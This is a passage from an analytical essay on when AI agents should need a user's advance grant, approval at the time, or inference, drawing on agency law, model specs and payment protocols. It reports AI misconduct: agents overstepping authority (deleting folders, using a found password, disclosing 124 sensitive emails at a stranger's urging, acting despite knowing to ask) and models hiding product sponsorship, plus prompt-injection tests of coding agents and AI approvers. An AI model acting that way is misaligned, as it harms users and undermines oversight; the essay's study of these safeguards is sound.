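Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes. If an AI agent reads "clean up" as permission to delete, a related model may do the same. The evidence suggests that the overlap is only partial. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could take over coding agents. With full access and no approver, the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts. With Auto-review, an approver from the same company, they succeeded in 5.83%, a reduction of more than two-thirds. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence about the approver, because the latest Claude models resisted nearly all of them without it.

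Those were attacks by outsiders, and shared misreadings of the user are harder to test. Anthropic's 52 cases of real overreach are useful here because an AI agent attempted each one, but the collection includes only cases that somebody noticed. If an agent, its approver and its user all misunderstand an instruction in the same way, the mistake may go unrecorded.

The most basic objection is that the user never considers the act. An approving model can estimate whether Omar would want to delete an old backup, and it might detect from the earlier commands that the AI agent has already deleted nineteen others. But unless Omar has mentioned that the twentieth holds the only copies of his photographs, the model can't take that into account. Where the law requires express consent so that the principal will stop and think, a model's approval does not serve that purpose, and the record it leaves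 shows only that a model approved the act.

PyTorch, a widely used open-source project for building AI models, also lets an AI reviewer approve some code changes by its own maintainers in place of a second person, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The system follows one at Meta that approves low-risk changes and leaves risky ones to people.

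Some enthusiastic users of auto mode draw a similar line for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) draws on interviews with staff at three companies, conducted for Anthropic, which presumably picked satisfied customers. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each step by hand when an AI agent works on live systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Zhou and Magnussen each reserve a whole category of messages for their own approval, regardless of how dangerous a particular message looks, much as Louisiana's code requires express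 authorization for every gift.

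## Which acts should still need an advance grant

Zhou and Magnussen decided for themselves which messages to reserve, but a general rule has to set defaults for people who never open the settings. For each act, the rule can let an AI agent proceed without asking, require approval at the time, require an advance grant, or forbid the act. The ease of asking users questions can support three quite different views about how many acts should need an advance grant.

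### Infer less, because asking is affordable

Express-grant rules were burdensome when missing authority took months to obtain. If the user can now supply it in seconds, forbidding an agent to infer authority is little more burdensome than requiring it to ask, and also protects the user from an overconfident agent. Judges reacted to the telegraph in much the same way. On this view, AI agents should need express authority for more acts than human agents do, perhaps including public posts and changes to security settings.

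Soto (2026) comes close to this position in *When One Task Becomes Another*. An AI agent can keep a legitimate goal and still invent workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto would require new authorization whenever the task materially changes, and would leave the decision to the system around the agent, because the agent itself is trying to finish. For example, an AI agent repairing a sales report might lack access to one file and then find a colleague's password in a shared folder. The instruction to fix the report should not authorize it to use that password, even though its goal is still the report.

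There is some evidence that an AI agent's own sense of when to ask is not enough. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a case in which an agent recognized that it should consult its owner before carrying out someone else's request about files, then carried it out anyway.

The best objection to requiring express authorization is that an agent must ask the user whenever it is not allowed to infer permission. If an AI agent takes 200 actions a day and asks about each one, at twenty seconds a question, the user spends about 67 minutes answering. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people who face frequent requests switch the checks off.

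A defender of a strict rule can reply that it need not cover every action. If it covers one in twenty, the questions take a little over three minutes, and one advance grant can answer many of them. This works for a short list of acts but less well for Soto's trigger, because someone has to decide when a task has "materially" changed. If that decision is left to a model, the model is another automated approver and will sometimes misclassify a workaround as an ordinary next step.

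### Replace advance grants with approval at the time

One could also conclude that advance grants are no longer needed. People wrote them because they expected to be at sea, abroad or ill when a decision had to be made. Unlike Barbara Forney, who granted authority in advance, a user with a phone can consider the specific act when it comes up, knowing the price, the recipient and the current circumstances.

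Few writers seem to argue outright that AI agents need no advance grants, but some guidance focuses mainly on approval just before the act. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* argues that people should keep control over how an AI agent pursues their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. In its example, an agent notices that a company is overspending on software subscriptions, and the company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations first. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes four levels of delegation. At the lowest, the AI agent may fill a shopping cart but completes nothing without an explicit yes.

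Approval at the time of an act protects users only if they judge the act, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. One reply is that the testers were asked too many questions, and that the questions were bad. Prompts that explained consequences helped in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and a user who receives two serious questions a week may do better still.

That is a fair reply for moderate stakes. But in the earlier example where a mistake cost 10,000, even a catch rate of 89% was too low when 10% of the proposed acts were unwanted. Suppose an advance grant screens out most of those, because people who never want such an act don't authorize it, and the unwanted share falls to 1%. With a catch rate of only 17%, the value of asking then rises from −740 to 16. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why approval at the time cannot replace an advance grant,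 which reduces the number of bad requests that reach a tired user.

### Settle most acts by default

If attention is the scarce resource, it may be best for agents to ask very little. Trębacz and colleagues take roughly this view of coding agents. In law, an agent can likewise act without asking by inferring specific authority from a general grant. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. One carrier charges $95 and the Postal Service charges $75. An agent who picks the more expensive carrier because the mail has been unreliable has probably acted within the authority given, and few principals would want a phone call about it.

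AI agents make such choices all day. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* therefore calls for them to fill in details that users leave out, while controlling their effects on the outside world. Similarly, at Rida's second level, the AI agent renews a subscription without asking if the price is within a spending limit and the service is on an approved list.

The supplier usually writes an AI agent's defaults, and its interests can differ from the user's. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the lower price.

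Defaults can also restrict agents, however, and someone other than the supplier can write them. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act has several that protect principals, such as a limit on the size of gifts and a rule that stops most agents from benefiting themselves. A default drafted by people with nothing to gain from it can save users' attention without letting the supplier set the rules to suit itself. It will still be wrong for some users, who need an easy-to-find way to change it.

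### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models must use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. The revised spec leaves a lot of room for inference, as the Restatement does.

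*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. The model should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when it finds an opportunity they may want. Otherwise, it should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It may not use delegation or indirect action to get around a prohibition.

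OpenAI also writes that a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is mainly a warning against paternalism, and one of its examples is a user who might regret an angry email. But it would also apply to an agent like Helen's son Paul, who was 90% sure what his mother would want, because he was predicting a decision she had not made.

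One change brings part of the Spec close to an express-grant rule. OpenAI ranks its instructions by who or what can override them. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level rule, a user can override a user-level rule explicitly, and context alone can override a guideline. The duty to control and communicate side effects has moved from root level to user level, so a user can now waive it, but only by explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference because of what users could already authorize.

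The older version (OpenAI, 2025) is still useful for judging when a question can help. It separated misunderstandings, such as a model interpreting "clean up my desktop" as an instruction to delete every file, from execution errors, in which the model interprets the task correctly but carries it out incorrectly. It told models to identify which actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Asking can prevent misunderstandings but often can't prevent execution errors. For example, GPT-5.6 had no uncertainty to raise with the user when it deleted a home folder while trying to set up a temporary one. The new version merges the two categories, which Mowshowitz would have kept separate.

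Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models is similar in practice. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, want Claude to ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but not to theorize too much about what the user really wants. Because waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, Claude should look for ways to ask questions without stopping work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be especially careful about destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

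Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. This allows Claude to use inference as a reason to refuse an action, but not as a reason to take one. If another AI agent passes on an approval it has no power to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, rather than as the approval itself.

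Both companies set some limits that no user can lift, such as those on help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For ordinary transactions, they mostly let the model judge whether to act or ask. This approach is much closer to the Restatement than to Louisiana's list. It is flexible, but it depends on AI agents noticing when an act needs a question even though its target is clear, which is the ability they have so far shown least reliably.

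OpenAI adds firmer controls in its "dots", AI agents introduced in 2026 that run continuously, each with its own computer. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and there is a separate check before it acts. A custom rule that names a kind of act is effectively an advance grant. As Yan's participants showed, users may still choose "ask me" for nearly everything.

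### Signed mandates for purchases

A seller who receives an order from an AI agent cannot see the user's settings. Payment companies and lawmakers have tried to solve this by letting the seller's computer check the agent's authority.

The European Union has updated its digital identity framework so that a person's electronic wallet can hold statements that others can verify. Such a statement could say, in Rida's example, that X may buy up to €100 on behalf of Y, and it can also specify how long the authority lasts and which acts it covers. Under most European civil law, a purchase beyond those limits generally does not bind the user, unless the user's own conduct led the seller to believe the AI agent had authority. The user's remaining claim may be against the company that supplied the tool. Rida cautioned in December 2025 that the wallets would arrive gradually.

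Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates for a similar purpose. As Google first described it, a shopper who was present would sign a mandate for the exact cart and price. A shopper who expected to be away could sign a mandate beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price, and the AI agent would buy only if those conditions were met. In agency law terms, the cart mandate is approval at the time, and the mandate signed beforehand is an advance grant.

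A signature is a good record that the seller can rely on, but it is much weaker evidence that the user wanted the particular purchase. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A signed limit of $40 would have authorized that purchase.

### A rule that rewards a chance to correct

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, already gives sellers a reason to let people catch mistakes they make when dealing with an automated system.

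Suppose Priya orders printer cartridges from a shop's automated system and types 100 instead of 10. If the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, she can avoid the order if she meets three conditions. Once she learns of the mistake, she must promptly tell the shop that she did not mean to be bound. She must take reasonable steps to return the cartridges, or destroy them if the shop asks. She must also not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

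If the system had shown her the quantity and asked her to confirm it, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake instead of this special protection. The rule fits Rasmusen's principle of the least-cost avoider. A shop can add one confirmation screen for all its customers more easily than each customer can guard against every typing error, so the shop bears the risk until it adds one.

However, the protection depends on whether the user had an opportunity to correct the error, so Priya can lose it even if she clicked "confirm" without looking. The drafters had no reason in 1999 to expect fifty confirmation screens a day. A supplier of AI agents could wrongly conclude from their rule that a prompt shifts responsibility to the user whether or not anyone could be expected to read it.

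It is also unclear whether the rule protects Priya when an AI agent shops for her. The rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with somebody else's system. If her agent reads 10 as 100, the error is not obviously hers, and the agent sees the confirmation screen instead of her. *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stern and Greenwood) treats it as well settled that under the Act such software can form contracts for its users, so Priya may be bound by the mistaken order. A court might read the rule generously, but she is safest if her agent shows her the quantity before it buys.

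### The dispute over whether agency law fits

All of this borrows from law about people, and scholars disagree about how much of it transfers to AI agents. In a 2025 paper, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, found that their fields closely match in needing a way to fill gaps in instructions, because neither a principal nor a programmer can list every constraint. They also found two gaps in computer science's account of agents: loyalty to the user and telling third parties whom the agent represents.

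Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly. They use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering that does both. One of their main tools is the application programming interface (API), a defined channel through which one program can make requests of another. If a shop's API accepts orders but has no command for changing a customer's address, an AI agent that uses it cannot change the address, however it interprets its instructions. A human agent, by contrast, can usually do what is forbidden and face the consequences later. Desai and Riedl would also add loyalty to the values that developers train into models.

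Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic. They accept that users delegate to AI agents much as they do to human ones, but argue that the legal relationship fails in three ways. First, model trainers, hosting companies, developers and users all shape the AI agent's behavior, so it is unclear who is principal and who is agent. Second, the software cannot reliably meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Third, it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so liability cannot deter it.

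Stern and Greenwood's partial solution is to treat the company as the agent. A customer who sues over a bad purchase could argue that the company operating the AI agent had agreed to act on the customer's behalf and therefore owed an agent's duties. A court would look at the terms of service, how the customer set up the software, and what third parties were led to believe. Companies may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, though some might accept the duties to win customers' trust. Cheong and colleagues doubt that any single company in the chain qualifies as the agent, and point out that the user has no contract with most of them.

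The company is the better candidate when one firm supplies the model, the surrounding software and the account, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do. The pessimists' case is stronger when a small developer combines one firm's model with another's tools.

Much of this dispute matters less for express-grant rules. Such a rule concerns what the principal has authorized, and a program can enforce it without being loyal or fearing a lawsuit. If anything, the case for such a rule is stronger when the agent owes no duties. The drafters of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act relied on advance authorization partly because banks did not have to investigate the agent. A user whose AI agent owes no duties, and whose supplier may owe few, has even less protection after the agent acts, so what the user allows beforehand matters more.

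### Four acts compared

To decide whether an act needs an advance grant, it helps to ask whether the user can undo it, whether the user can judge the agent's clarifying question when it arrives, and who gains from the act. The act's name alone does not show whether a grant is needed. The last column, on who gains, is about the AI agent's supplier because the agent owns nothing.

| Act | Can the user undo it? | Can the user judge the question? | Does the supplier gain? |
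|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file | Almost always | Yes | No |
| Buying a $40 item | Usually, by returning it | Mostly, but not whether a cheaper one exists | Perhaps, from sponsored products |
| Deleting a production database | Only with a working backup | Only with technical knowledge and the right facts | Not directly |
| Giving away the user's money | Rarely | Usually, if the recipient is genuine | Perhaps, from fees or partnerships |

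Renaming a file should usually require neither an advance grant nor approval at the time. If an AI agent is 95% sure of the name the user wants, and a wrong name takes a minute to fix, guessing wastes three seconds on average, which is less time than it takes to read a prompt. Even someone who wants AI agents to infer less should leave this to inference. The exception is a file that other programs find by its name, where a new name can break a website. An AI agent should check for that itself before asking the user.

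**Buying a $40 item.** Suppose returning an unwanted item costs $10 in postage and trouble. If the AI agent is 95% confident that the user wants the item, the expected cost of buying it without asking is 50 cents. Asking takes 20 seconds of the user's time, which costs about 17 cents at $30 an hour, so the agent should ask. At 99% confidence, which is plausible for the same coffee the user buys every month, the expected cost falls to 10 cents and asking is not worthwhile.

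Approval at the time of purchase therefore suits a new item, since the user can judge a picture and a price. A modest standing budget suits repeat orders. It should limit the monthly total as well as each purchase, because 25 purchases of $40 add up to $1,000 even though each looks harmless. Neither method deals with the supplier's financial interest, because a user who approves the $450 item still doesn't know about the one at $425. Letting the supplier take money from sellers is the act that needs express consent here, and the supplier should have to disclose the arrangement when it asks for that consent.

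**Deleting a production database**, the live one that a business and its customers are using, should still need an advance grant. Approval at the time would work much better if the prompt showed how many customers the data covers and when anyone last tested the backup, instead of just the command. But the user still may not know what else depends on the database, and a mistake could end the business. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested also acted almost as often on live systems as on contained ones.

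Both safeguards seem justified here. The owner should first authorize deletion of that particular database, and a person who understands it should then approve when the AI agent is about to delete it. One way to enforce this, suggested by Desai and Riedl's approach, is to give the agent's account no power to delete until the owner makes the grant. This also answers the complaint about attention, because an agent without that power has no reason to send a prompt.

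Sometimes it is better to make an act reversible than to require an advance grant for it. If the system hides a deleted database for thirty days before erasing it, the user can undo a mistake, and approval at the time of deletion is probably enough. This is not always possible, because a leaked password or data that the law requires a company to erase may need to disappear at once.

An advance-grant rule is hardest to justify for gifts of the user's money, because the user can easily decide when the question comes up. "Send $200 to your sister?" takes no technical knowledge to answer, and a competent user can answer it better on the day than a year earlier. If the user told the agent to make the gift, that instruction is already an express grant for that gift, and a further document would be pointless.

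The rule matters for gifts that the AI agent thinks of or that someone other than the user suggests. An AI agent told to "manage my money" reads emails from strangers, some of whom ask for donations. Cheong and colleagues describe AI agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after a non-owner called the request urgent. A user who has never authorized gifts should not have to notice and reject each such appeal in a confirmation prompt. The agent should refuse by default, and few people would miss many good opportunities as a result.

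An advance grant also protects users whose judgment is failing, while approval at the time gives them no protection. A limit of $50 a month on donations to two named charities, set while the user is well, still holds on a day when the user would approve anything, but only if the user cannot raise it with one click. Easy communication makes it simple to change an advance grant as well as to approve an act, so an increase should take effect only after a delay or with the agreement of a second person whom the user chose earlier.
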